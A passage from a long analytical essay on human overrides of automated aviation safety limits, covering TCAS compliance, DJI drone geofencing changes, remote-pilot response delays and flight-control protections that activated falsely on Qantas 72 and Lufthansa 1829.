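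EUROCONTROL has good reasons for leaving visual contact off its list. IFATCA warns pilots not to assume that the aircraft they can see is the one on the TCAS display. Even if it is, they do not know what its crew is about to do. In November 2011 a controller had trouble reading the altitude labels on a radar display and cleared a Finnair Boeing 757 to descend towards a Thomas Cook 757. The Finnair crew received a "climb" advisory but kept descending, and reported that they had the other aircraft in sight throughout. The Thomas Cook crew had started to descend as instructed, and their TCAS had to issue a "climb" advisory instead. The Finnair crew may well have been able to stay clear, but they made the encounter harder for the Thomas Cook crew, who were responding correctly.

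Deliberate decisions explain only part of the problem. EUROCONTROL estimated from the survey that pilots fail to follow about 11% of advisories, far below the roughly 45% in the radar data. Pilots can report a decision to ignore TCAS, but they may not realise that they responded too slowly or too gently. The gap is only a rough guide because the survey was voluntary and relied on memory, but it suggests that many of the failures in Europe are errors the crew never noticed.

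Such errors are easy to understand because resolution advisories are rare. Drozdowski and Michalski found one per 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years. The pilot then has to fly a delicate manoeuvre using a relatively unfamiliar indicator, and FlightGlobal reports that pilots often over-react as a result. Training helps only if it resembles the real event. The survey found that pilots whose instructors do not warn them that an advisory is coming tend to react better in flight. Pilots practise crossing advisories, which send an aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time.

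The wording of the advice can also cause errors. In older TCAS software, the advisory "adjust vertical speed" didn't specify a direction, and some pilots increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. According to EUROCONTROL, this was the most common advisory, accounting for up to two-thirds of the total. Version 7.1 replaced it with "level off".

Past false alarms probably make pilots less willing to comply, but the evidence is indirect. Level-off advisories often occur when an aircraft climbs quickly towards a cleared altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft. The crew already plans to stop climbing, but TCAS does not take this into account, so the advice can seem pointless. American pilots also complied less on parallel approaches, where unnecessary advisories are common. But they could often see the other traffic there, which may explain the lower compliance, and neither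 data set tracks individual pilots from one alarm to the next.

Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes a function designed to reduce these alarms. It automatically slows the climb or descent when a traffic advisory sounds close to the target altitude. The aircraft still levels off where the crew intended, usually without a resolution advisory.

Low compliance with TCAS advisories is dangerous mainly when pilots ignore the ones they need. Londner and Moss tested whether this happens by simulating almost four million encounters, chosen so that TCAS was often needed to avoid a near miss. They gave each pilot a probability of complying based on radar data. The simulated pilots were least likely to comply in encounters where doing so would have helped most, so a model that applied the average compliance rate to every encounter underestimated the risk. However, the radar data came mostly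 from safe encounters, and pilots may take more notice of advisories when they can see another aircraft getting close.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's crew followed the TCAS advisory, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided about half a minute after the advisories began, killing 71 people (Fortune, 2015).

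Both crews were following instructions they had reason to trust. The controller did not know what TCAS had told them, and his instruction would have separated the aircraft if the 757 had stayed level. Once one crew did not follow TCAS, coordination between the TCAS units made things worse, because the 757 would have been safer if its crew had ignored TCAS too.

In a bulletin published that month, EUROCONTROL (2002) describes a similar conflict between two aircraft at 7,000 feet. The controller, busy with another problem, told a Boeing 737 to descend. A few seconds later the crew of the other aircraft, an ATR 72, got a TCAS advisory to descend too. The ATR's pilot followed the advisory and immediately reported it to the controller.

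Pilots should now follow TCAS when it contradicts a controller, and report the advisory so that the controller stops issuing instructions. Crews do not always do this. In a case described in *TCAS RA Survey*, a controller's mistake in June 2011 put a Germanwings A319 and a Hahn Air business jet on conflicting tracks over Switzerland. The Hahn Air crew received a "climb" advisory but accepted the controller's clearance to descend. The aircraft passed 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically. Both Hahn Air pilots were experienced managers at the company, and investigators could not explain their decision.

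TCAS's designers also changed the software to cope with a crew that does not comply. Version 7.0 could fail to reverse its instructions if the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height, which can happen when one crew follows TCAS and the other follows a controller. EUROCONTROL explains that version 7.1 detects the crew that isn't responding and reverses the other crew's instruction. It does so only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the aircraft are closest. In a repeat of Überlingen, the 757's crew might hear "climb now" while the Tupolev continued down. The 757's crew would still have to abandon a manoeuvre they had just begun, and the radar study suggests that many crews would not do this correctly.

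### Letting the autopilot follow the advice

On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can follow a TCAS advisory itself. A traffic advisory arms the function and a resolution advisory activates it. For a climb or descent, the autopilot aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute beyond the minimum that TCAS requires. This complies with the advisory while avoiding a large change of altitude that might cause a conflict with a third aircraft. When the danger is over, the aircraft returns towards its selected altitude at 1,000 feet per minute. If the pilot is flying by hand, the same function shows guidance on the main flight display, so the pilot does not have to follow the less familiar indicator.

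The AP/FD TCAS manoeuvre is automatic, but the crew can override it at any time by disconnecting the autopilot. Auto GCAS also allows an override, though its recovery is far more forceful. According to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, the manoeuvre starts within three to five seconds at 0.15 to 0.25g. That is barely quicker than the pilot response TCAS is designed for, so the main gain is reliability.

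A small gain in speed could still be useful. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, a 2011 European simulation study, found significant safety benefits when automatic responses began within four seconds, even if only half of aircraft had TCAS. Airbus's three-to-five-second range is partly above that limit. The study also tested issuing advisories three seconds later and having the autopilot respond after two seconds. This made the advisories fit better with controllers' work, for much the same reason that Auto GCAS can avoid interrupting a low-flying pilot.

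Airbus's only in-service figure is for how often crews accept the function. Crews left the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories over more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights. Airbus doesn't say how many advisories there were, but if the flights averaged eight hours and advisories were as frequent as in EUROCONTROL's data, there would have been about 160, and crews would have disconnected the autopilot in about 14. Airbus has an interest in promoting its product, and the figure doesn't show whether crews who disconnected the autopilot flew the advisory correctly by hand. Among Airbus's older models, the A330 and the A320 family, the function was active on only about a third of aircraft in September 2021, although Airbus says many of the rest already had the necessary equipment.

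In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) had airline pilots fly a simulator in busy traffic arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth and urged them to use their best judgement. On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs. Changing the traffic display made no significant difference, but a training programme was effective. Having the autopilot fly the advisory increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with crossing climbs.

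In a crossing climb, TCAS tells the crew to climb through the altitude of an aircraft that is above them. This can be right if the other aircraft is descending quickly enough to be below them when the two pass. But to a pilot watching the display, the autopilot seems to be climbing into the traffic, which may be why compliance fell. Other work by Pritchett supports this explanation. *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) reports that pilots in an earlier experiment let the automation fly the manoeuvre in 83% of runs, and generally disconnected it when the advisory was confusing and conflicted with a controller's instructions. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) similarly found better compliance overall, but pilots disengaged the automation in some of the situations that pilots had historically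 handled wrongly when flying by hand.

Automation is therefore good at correcting slow and weak responses, which make up most of the shortfall in EUROCONTROL's data. It helps much less when a pilot disagrees with the advice. At Überlingen, it would have helped only if the Tupolev's crew had let the autopilot climb while a controller was urging them to descend, and the pilots Pritchett studied tended to disconnect the automation in that kind of conflict. Removing the override would prevent this, but it would also keep a crew from avoiding terrain or a third aircraft without a transponder, which TCAS cannot detect.

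The automation also left pilots with extra work after a conflict ended. Pritchett found that they had trouble remembering which autopilot modes they had been using and which speed or altitude the controller had assigned. A crew could therefore follow the advisory correctly and still violate its clearance when returning to its original flight path.

Software flying an aircraft could start the manoeuvre at once, without the risk that a pilot is startled or forgets their training. Requiring a remote pilot to approve the manoeuvre would bring back the delay and add that of the radio link. The software's designers would also have to decide in advance whether it follows TCAS or the controller when their instructions conflict. If it always followed TCAS, it would do what the 757's crew did at Überlingen, and it would still depend on the crew of the other aircraft following TCAS too.

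## Whether remote operators use the final say well

Until January 2025, the motors of a DJI drone in the United States could be blocked from starting beside an airport. The drone now shows a warning and lets the operator decide. DroneXL (2026) reports that DJI made more than 96% of the drones that FAA-funded researchers detected in US airspace, so one software update made mandatory limits advisory for almost the whole fleet. Most DJI owners keep their drones in sight, and many fly for fun. Crews who supervise larger aircraft from a ground station may be hundreds of kilometres away and have only seconds to decide, so the evidence on hobbyists applies to them only partly.

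### How DJI locked a zone

DJI began blocking flights around airports in 2013, although no rule required it to. According to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025), the company added more zones in 2015 and 2016, after a drone crash-landed on the White House lawn. The software compared the drone's satellite position with a stored map. *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues, 2019) describes four types of zone on that map.

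| Zone | What happened | How the operator could fly anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The app showed a message | Nothing to unlock |
| Enhanced Warning | The app showed a message and restricted flight | Override it in the app |
| Authorization | The app showed a message and restricted flight | Unlock it with a verified DJI account |
| Restricted | The app showed a message and prevented flight | Arrange access with DJI |

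At an airport, the drone could not take off or fly inside an inner circle. Beyond the circle, DJI imposed a ceiling that started at 66 feet and rose outwards at 15 degrees for up to a mile. At that slope, the ceiling passes 400 feet, the usual legal limit for small drones in the United States, about 1,250 feet beyond the circle. Farther out, the lock would not have affected an operator who stayed below the legal limit.

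An Authorization Zone was a mandatory constraint that the operator could override on the ground, with plenty of time to think. A Restricted Zone was closer to a hard limit because only DJI could lift it.

Determined people could get around both. A former member of a counter-drone team writes in Commercial UAV News that pilots could obtain an unlocking code or use a hack. The writer still "loved" the feature. Dozens of times, the team saw someone inside protected airspace switching a DJI drone off and on, apparently trying to work out why the motors would not start. The delay gave police time to find the pilot before take-off. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that a lock can stop careless pilots.

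### From a lock to a warning

DJI made the change in Europe first. DJI (2025) lists the United Kingdom, Belgium, Germany and France among the countries that switched from January 2024, followed by Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg in June. The American update on 13 January 2025 replaced DJI's map with FAA data and turned Restricted Zones into Enhanced Warning Zones, where the app alerts the operator but no longer stops the drone.

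DJI argued that aviation authorities now publish their own maps, that regulators hold the operator responsible for the flight, and that Remote ID makes rule-breakers easier to find. (Remote ID is a radio signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position, along with the position of its controller or take-off point.)

The argument about official maps does not by itself justify removing the lock, because DJI could have locked the FAA's zones instead. But much of the airspace on the FAA's maps is open to anyone with permission, so a lock would have to check whether the pilot has it. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by a group of universities that does research for the FAA, shows how hard that would be. Around Terre Haute, Indiana, the researchers detected 376 flights but could match only 121 to an approval in the FAA's automated system. Some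 of the other 255 may have been illegal, but others probably had a different kind of permission, and a lock that checked only the automated system would have stopped those too.

The old lock put a similar burden on lawful users. A surveyor with FAA permission to inspect a roof could still arrive to find the drone locked, because DJI's map was separate from the FAA's. If DJI had drawn the zone too wide or failed to remove an old one, the surveyor had to spend time unlocking the drone or lose the job. Someone planning to break the law could look for a hack instead. DJI did not say in its announcement how often its maps blocked lawful flights, so it is hard to weigh this burden against the safety benefit. A map error now delays the surveyor much less, since a warning takes only a moment to dismiss, but an operator who sees many mistaken warnings may start dismissing all of them.

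Remote ID is a weaker substitute for a lock than DJI suggests. It can help police find a pilot, but only if someone nearby has a receiver. ASSURE received two-thirds of its Remote ID messages from within a mile, and the United States has no consolidated network of receivers. As of April 2025, only about half of commercial drone registrations and 31% of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment. More than a third of the flights ASSURE timed lasted less than five minutes, so many pilots could have packed up before the police arrived.

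Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected to the removal of geofencing, saying there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had "contributed significantly to aviation safety". He was particularly worried about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Engadget quotes his claim but not the evidence for it. It also reports that drones under 250 grams lose the geofence and can fly with Remote ID switched off. A DJI drone of that size damaged the wing of a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles the week before DJI removed the American locks. The collision shows how much harm a small drone can do, but the change can't have caused it.

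European law already favoured warnings over locks. The EU's product rules for drones (Delegated Regulation 2019/945) require geo-awareness on most classes of consumer drone above the lightest. The operator must be able to load official data on restricted zones, and the drone must warn the operator of a likely breach, or when it cannot determine its position well enough for the function to work. The rules do not require a lock that keeps the drone out of restricted zones, but a manufacturer may add one if the drone clearly informs the operator when the lock is blocking it.

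DJI staggered the rollout because geo-awareness needs a digital map from each country. It started with countries whose maps met the technical standards and planned to update the rest of the EU in January 2025. If it kept to that schedule, European owners in 2026 have warnings based on national maps and no lock from DJI.

### What operators did when they could choose

Wallace and Kiernan of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and their colleagues monitored DJI drones in Tampa, Florida, for 19 days in early 2018, while DJI's locks were still in place. A receiver on a commercial building picked up 258 usable detections from 77 drones. None were in Restricted Zones and two were in Authorization Zones, but 129 (50%) were in Enhanced Warning Zones and 227 (88%) were in at least one Warning Zone. The researchers concluded that geofencing works only if it restricts the flight in some way.

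The figures fit that conclusion but do not prove it, because the study did not adjust for the area each type of zone covered. If Restricted Zones had covered 5% of the places where people would otherwise have flown, about 13 of the 258 detections should have been inside them, and the chance of seeing none would be about two in a million. If they had covered only 0.5%, the chance would be better than one in four. Both calculations treat the detections as independent, which is a generous assumption because 77 drones produced them all. Likewise, the 88% figure is a sign of recklessness only if Warning Zones covered much less than 88% of the places where people wanted to fly.

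The study also can't measure how many people a warning deterred. An operator who read the message and decided not to fly would either be missing from the data or appear as a very short flight. The receiver recorded a maximum altitude of zero for 50 of the 258 detections and a duration of zero for 80, so some of the operators counted as ignoring a warning may never have taken off. Flying despite a warning could also be legal. Still, the 50% figure is a reason to worry about the new system, since most American operators now get only warnings.

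ASSURE later gathered a much larger sample by running seven Remote ID receivers at five sites, four in Indiana and one in Florida, between November 2023 and November 2024. The researchers chose the sites partly for convenience, because they couldn't get access to large hub airports, and they warn against applying the results to the whole country. The receivers also missed every drone without Remote ID, which may include those whose owners care least about the rules.

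Altitude gives a better comparison than location because most of these drones had two height limits. The law generally requires small drones to stay below 400 feet, but operators can fly them higher. DJI's software also has a built-in ceiling of 1,640 feet (500 metres). Of 6,037 flights with altitude data, 9.4% peaked between 400 and 500 feet and 12.9% at 500 feet or more.

| Highest point of the flight | Flights |
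|---|---|
| 350 to 400 ft | 1,441 |
| 400 to 450 ft | 410 |
| 450 to 500 ft | 163 |
| 1,550 to 1,600 ft | 9 |
| 1,600 to 1,650 ft | 51 |
| 1,650 to 1,700 ft | 1 |

Flights clustered just below 400 feet, so the legal limit clearly influences many operators, although some may have set a lower ceiling in the app. More than a fifth of flights went above 400 feet. Fifty-one flights peaked in the band containing the enforced ceiling of 1,640 feet, and only one peaked in the band above. Many of those 51 flights would presumably have climbed higher without the software limit.

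Some flights above 400 feet were legal. Drones are allowed to fly higher near a tall structure, and ASSURE found no violations among 88 flights it checked near buildings and towers. Remote ID also allows altitude errors of up to 150 feet, which could explain many of the 410 flights just over the limit, but not those above 1,000 feet.

The airport data are harder to interpret. ASSURE compared 5,171 flights with 43 aerodromes, 36 of them heliports, and found that flights came within half a nautical mile only at heliports. In Tampa, DJI had locked the area around the main airport but given the downtown heliports only Warning Zones, so the result would fit with locks working and warnings not working. However, heliports are also more numerous, harder to recognise from the ground and missing from the charts that drone pilots use, which could also explain the result. The researchers measured distance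 from a point near the middle of each airfield, so a drone more than half a nautical mile away could still be near a runway. One flight at Columbus, Indiana, was on the airfield itself, just south of the main runway.

Some drones flew where they should not have even while DJI's locks were in place, so removing the locks took away an imperfect barrier. On 24 July 2024, the FAA restricted flights over part of Indianapolis for a VIP's visit. ASSURE detected two DJI drones flying during the restriction. It suspected one belonged to the police but thought the other was too badly placed to be helping with security. Either the second operator had unlocked the drone or DJI's map did not include the restriction.

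### The comparison that would settle it

ASSURE and the writer in Commercial UAV News both expect the change to cause more incursions, but ASSURE's data end two months before the American update. Its follow-on study, *Analyze Drone Traffic*, covers November 2024 to December 2025. The study's summary mentions a significant share of flights above the FAA's altitude limits near airports but does not compare the periods before and after the update. The evidence cited on either side of the dispute therefore doesn't measure the effect of the change.

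A good comparison would use the same receivers in the same places, and the same months of the year because drone flying is very seasonal. ASSURE counted 24 flights in December 2023 and 961 in May 2024, though part of that increase came from installing more receivers. Researchers would also need an archived copy of DJI's old map to count how many flights per thousand entered a formerly locked zone without permission in each period. DJI's update takes effect only once the operator accepts it in the app, so they would need to leave out the first few months or find out which drones had updated.

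Drones from other manufacturers could serve as a control group, since DJI's update did not affect them. If their incursions rose by as much as DJI's, something other than the update was responsible. But they make up only about 4% to 14% of detected drones, depending on the sample and the month.

The sample would have to be large. Suppose one flight in a thousand entered a formerly locked zone before the change and two in a thousand afterwards. With 6,000 flights in each period, about as many as ASSURE had, researchers would expect roughly 6 incursions before and 12 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 60,000 flights in each period, they would expect 60 before and 120 after, a difference that would almost never occur by chance.

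Europe might provide a better test, because DJI removed its locks there in stages. If incursions rose in Germany and France early in 2024 but not until 2025 in the countries that switched last, removing the locks would be the likely cause. The test would need comparable detection data from several countries.

### An automated pilot that leaves the danger to its crew

The Georgia Institute of Technology ran a more controlled comparison in a flight simulator, reported by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*. The 28 participants, aged 19 to 35, each played an analyst rather than a pilot, on board an aircraft that software was flying along a coast. The analyst had to pick out armed enemy ships among fishing boats and cargo vessels. Each enemy ship had a danger zone, shown as a ring on the analyst's screen, and the aircraft took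 damage if it entered one.

In one version, the automated pilot followed a fixed search pattern and ignored the rings, so the analyst had to change its next waypoint to keep the aircraft out of danger. In the other, the automated pilot planned a route around the rings and used a filter like the one described earlier for a height floor, but the analyst could still redirect the aircraft. The experiment compared an advisory constraint with an enforced one. The researchers tested both versions with few ships and with many, and measured damage, mission time and whether participants could answer a question about the situation afterwards.

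With few ships, the aircraft took almost no damage in either version. With many, damage rose when the analyst handled avoidance but stayed low in most runs when the software did. Missions took longer with the software, partly because it kept the aircraft away from enemy ships. Results were also more consistent with the software. On a 0-to-1 score combining damage and time, the middle half of participants spanned 0.163 when they handled avoidance themselves and 0.057 when the software helped.

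Busy people, then, did worse with the final say than software did, at least when the limit was correct. But when danger zones overlapped or closed in on the aircraft, the filter sometimes could not find a safe command, and the aircraft flew on into the zone. The software gave no warning, and participants who did not notice and steer away took damage. These failures produced some of the worst scores in the experiment.

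An override is of little use if the human does not know when to use it. Agbeyibor and colleagues did not test a failure alarm like Have Leash's, so it is unclear how many of their participants would have recovered in time with one.

The participants also seemed to know less about what was going on when the software steered around danger for them. With many ships, 44.4% correctly answered a question about the mission, compared with 70.3% when they had to steer around danger themselves. Part of this gap may come from the questions. After one busy mission, participants had to say how many red targets had appeared, and after the other, which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. The second question may have been harder.

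Professional remote pilots would have more training than these volunteers and a better idea of how the automation fails. They would also have to work over a radio link, which the volunteers, sitting in a mock cabin, did not. But the task is quite similar. Like remote operators, the analysts watched a moving map, set waypoints and had other work to do.

### How long a remote pilot takes to turn

A remote pilot cannot look out for other aircraft, so larger drones use detect-and-avoid systems, whose sensors and software find nearby traffic and alert the pilot. If the pilot has the final say, the warning must reach the ground station, and the pilot must notice it, choose a manoeuvre and enter it, perhaps after talking to an air traffic controller. The command must then travel back to the aircraft.

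Suppose a drone is flying head-on towards a light aircraft at 100 knots, and the alert comes 40 seconds before they would collide. The drone turns at the standard rate of three degrees per second, for up to 90 degrees. The response times in the table are invented to show how delays add up. The last column shows how far the drone has moved to one side by the time they would have collided, assuming the other pilot does nothing.

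| Who decides | Delay before the turn | Distance to one side |
|---|---|---|
| The drone turns by itself | 1 s | 4,700 ft |
| The pilot takes 10 s to decide and 4 s to enter the turn, with a link delay of 1 s each way | 16 s | 2,200 ft |
| The same pilot has a link delay of 3 s each way | 20 s | 1,600 ft |
| The pilot has the 1 s link but spends another 10 s talking to a controller | 26 s | 800 ft |

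In this example, the pilot's thinking causes more delay than the radio link. A slow link still matters, because each second lost late in the encounter reduces the separation by more than 100 feet. When the pilot talks to a controller first, the separation is not much more than the 500 feet that Londner and Moss use as the horizontal limit for a near miss.

A pilot on board would avoid the link delay and perhaps some of the time spent entering a command, but crews on board are often slow to respond to TCAS alerts too, so being remote makes an existing problem worse. An earlier alert could compensate but would cause more false alarms. Alternatively, the drone could turn by itself if the pilot has not responded with, say, 25 seconds left. After the one-second delay, it would turn for about 24 seconds and end up about 2,200 feet to one side. The pilot would have 15 seconds to make a different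 choice, and an absent pilot would be no worse off than one who took 16 seconds to respond.

### When the link drops

Losing the radio link changes how every type of constraint works except a hard limit. An advisory constraint stops working because its warning reaches nobody. A prompt for the remote pilot's confirmation gets no answer, so the designer must decide in advance whether the system treats silence as a yes or a no. A recovery that the pilot can normally cancel becomes a hard limit until the link returns.

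Every drone that relies on a remote operator also needs rules for what to do when the link fails. It might hover or circle until the link returns, land where it is, continue its planned route, or fly home. DJI says it was the first company to offer an automatic return to home when a drone loses its connection or its battery runs critically low.

An automatic return rule can be wrong for the drone's location. On 15 February 2024, a DJI Mini 3 struck the 811-foot Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis at a height of about 658 feet and fell to the ground. The drone had been broadcasting an emergency status, and ASSURE thinks it was probably flying itself back to its operator, who was about two blocks away on the other side of the building. The researchers could not determine what triggered the return, so a lost link is only one possibility. For the drone to clear the tower, somebody would have had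 to set a return height above 811 feet before the emergency began.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose a drone loses its link on one side of a no-fly zone and its home is on the other. Flying straight back would break the limit, but if the drone treats the zone as a hard limit and cannot plan a way around it, it may hover at the boundary until its battery runs out. A remote pilot could easily direct it around the zone or to a safe landing place, but not without the link. The designer therefore has to rank the rules beforehand or give the drone software that can plan a detour.

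Once a drone can stay within its limits without help, supporters of enforcement can ask why it should stop doing so when the link returns. The best answer is that the operator may have information the drone lacks, as in the earlier example of a missing walker on a low ledge. This justifies letting the operator override the limit, but not leaving the drone unprotected whenever the operator gives no instruction.

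Lost links probably matter less to hobbyists. In ASSURE's data, the median flight stayed within 619 feet of the operator, and only 3% went beyond a nautical mile. Most of these operators could have seen their drones throughout and perhaps walked to wherever they landed, but the operator of a delivery drone 20 kilometres away could do neither.

### One supervisor, many aircraft

Operators of delivery and survey drones want one person to supervise many aircraft, because paying a pilot for each would cost too much. The military is also interested. Agbeyibor and colleagues cite a 2024 report of an exercise in which one US Air Force special operations crew flew three Reaper drones.

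A supervisor's attention does not thin out evenly as aircraft are added. Suppose each aircraft raises an alert every 30 minutes on average, and each alert takes the supervisor one minute to handle. If the alerts arrive at random and the supervisor takes them in order, the average wait before a new alert gets any attention is

wait = ρs / 2(1 − ρ)

where s is the time each alert takes and ρ is the share of the time that the supervisor is busy.

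| Aircraft | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 6 s |
| 10 | 33% | 15 s |
| 20 | 67% | 60 s |
| 25 | 83% | 150 s |

Increasing a supervisor's load from 5 aircraft to 10 adds nine seconds to an alert's average wait, but increasing it from 20 to 25 adds a minute and a half. With 20 aircraft, two out of three alerts arrive while the supervisor is busy, even though the supervisor is idle a third of the time and may appear to have spare capacity.

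In the head-on encounter, a remote pilot with one aircraft began the turn after 16 seconds. If a supervisor of ten aircraft took another 15 seconds to reach the alert, the drone would have only nine seconds to turn. It would be about 350 feet to one side when the two aircraft met. With 20 aircraft and an average wait, the collision would happen before the supervisor looked at the alert.

Real supervisors can do better than the formula predicts by handling urgent alerts first, if the display ranks them correctly. They can also do worse, because alerts tend to come together. A thunderstorm or a radio failure could affect every aircraft in an area at once, which the formula assumes never happens. Switching between aircraft also takes time, since the supervisor has to work out where each one is and what it was doing.

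Watching the screen more closely may not help much. Agbeyibor and colleagues tracked participants' eyes and found that they looked longer at the control station when there were more ships, but this did not improve their awareness of the situation. The researchers want to try an automated pilot that adjusts its speed and manoeuvres to how engaged the human seems to be, but they have not yet tested it.

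The more aircraft a person supervises, the fewer limits can safely remain advisory. A supervisor of 20 drones could still decide whether to divert one around bad weather ten minutes ahead, because waiting a minute for the decision does little harm. Collision avoidance, minimum heights and nearby boundaries would have to be mandatory, with an override for the rare occasion when the supervisor happens to be watching the right aircraft and correctly judges that its software is wrong.

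## How often an enforced limit is itself wrong

An override is worth having only if enforced limits are sometimes wrong, and accident reports show that they are. A limit can act when there is no danger because a sensor has failed, or it can restrict a pilot in a situation its designers did not plan for. The reports explain in detail how this happens but are less helpful on how often, because people tend to investigate a false activation only if it hurts or frightens someone. The best-documented cases all come from airliners, whose crews could compare instruments, ask for help and try switches, while an aircraft flown by software may have nobody to do these things.

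### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board when one of its three air data units began sending false readings to the flight control computers. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the report by Australia's accident investigators (ATSB), the unit was probably labelling the value of one quantity as another.

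The autopilot disconnected, and the crew got both stall and overspeed warnings. The captain saw that his display was unreliable and flew by the other instruments. Two minutes after the fault began, the computers calculated an angle of attack of 26°, although the true angle was about 2°, and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall. The captain pulled back immediately, but for about 1.8 seconds his stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The aircraft lost 690 feet. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, more gently, and the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers had been sitting without a seat belt.

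The crew could have prevented both dives by switching off the air data part of the faulty unit. But they received no message to do so and had no reason to think the fault could affect the flight controls. Airbus then issued a procedure for the fault. When another Qantas A330 had the same fault that December, its crew switched the unit off after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive.

The A330's computers normally used the average of angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2. If either strayed too far from the median of all three sensors, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next pair of readings without comparing them with the third sensor. A single false spike therefore had no effect. On Flight 72, one spike started the 1.2-second wait and another was present when it ended. The second spike was 50.6°, and averaging it with the correct 2.3° from the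 other sensor gave about 26°. A larger spike would have done less harm, because an average above 30° would have taken the computers out of normal law and the nose-down command would have been 6° of elevator instead of 10°.

Airbus had introduced this flaw while fixing another one. Sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the fuselage, so the same disturbed airflow can affect both. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, both briefly gave wrong readings, and the system rejected sensor 1's correct reading because it differed from theirs. Airbus rewrote the software shared by the A330 and A340 to prevent this, and the new version included the 1.2-second wait.

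In their safety assessment, Airbus's analysts considered a false nose-down command "that cannot be counteracted by the crew". They found only one way it could happen, two air data units sending wrong angles at the same time, and put the chance of that at less than one in a billion per flight hour. They missed the possibility that two badly timed spikes from one unit could also cause it.

The ATSB knew of no other such dive in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. The rate is hard to estimate from a single event and could plausibly be anywhere between one in five million hours and one in a billion. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft. The 10° command was close to the largest the system could give, and after the second dive the computers' fault checks took the aircraft out of normal law. Below 500 feet, the stall protection waited two seconds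 before acting, which was longer than any spike could last before the computers rejected the unit.

### Why several sensors can be wrong together

Engineers guard against a failed sensor by fitting several (redundancy) and comparing their readings (voting). If three sensors read 2.3°, 2.4° and 50.6°, the average is 18.4°, which could look like a stall, but the middle value is 2.4°. Using the middle value works whatever the faulty sensor reads, as long as the other two are right. With only one sensor, the computer has no other reading to compare. With two, it can detect a disagreement but may not be able to tell which sensor is wrong, so the safest response may be to switch the protection off.

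Voting relies on sensors failing independently. Suppose each of three sensors has one chance in 100,000 of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of two failing in the same hour is about three in ten billion. If instead one failure in a hundred has a cause that also knocks out a second sensor, such as ice or a maintenance mistake, the chance of a double failure is about one in seven million, which is 500 times higher. More sensors of the same type would not help much, because the same ice could block them too.

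The A320 that crashed near Perpignan in 2008 had a common fault of this kind. Flight Safety Foundation reports that water got into two angle-of-attack sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft three days before the flight. The water froze at around 32,000 feet, and both vanes stopped moving. The frozen sensors kept the stall protection from acting when the crew needed it.

Duplicate software can share a fault as well. Each A330 flight control computer has one channel that issues commands and another that checks them. Separate teams wrote the software for the two channels but worked from the same specification, which contained the flaw, so the checking channel calculated nearly the same dive command. It reported a fault only because the two channels read the sensors at slightly different moments.

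### Lufthansa Flight 1829

On 5 November 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors froze on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao for Munich. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* reports that sensor 1 stuck at 4.2° eight minutes after departure and sensor 2 at 4.6° a minute later. Both angles were probably about right for the climb at the time.

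Frozen angle-of-attack sensors became dangerous as the aircraft sped up, because Airbus's stall protection acts at a smaller angle at higher Mach numbers. The forum thread *OEB Alpha Prot* quotes a bulletin describing the result. Once the threshold falls below the frozen reading, the computers lower the nose. This would normally reduce the angle of attack and end the correction, but a frozen sensor doesn't register the change. If the aircraft also speeds up in the descent, the threshold falls further. In the worst case, the pilot cannot stop the nose-down command even with the stick fully back.

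The A321 lost 4,000 feet before the crew regained control, according to BFU (2015), Germany's accident investigator. They had to keep pulling on the stick to stay level while they exchanged messages with maintenance staff on the ground. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* reports that the crew first switched off the third air data unit, as maintenance suggested, but this made no difference and they turned it back on. About 12 minutes later, the maintenance staff worked out from the data that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. They suggested switching off units 1 and 2, then wrote that unit 2 alone might be enough. The BFU records that the crew switched off unit 2 two minutes after the last message, and the aircraft went into alternate law and they could stop pulling.

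The crew could therefore override the protection with a switch for a data unit, but they needed outside help to find the right one. A single switch for direct control, like the one on Boeing's 777, would have saved them the search, but a crew who mistook a real stall warning for a false one could also use it.

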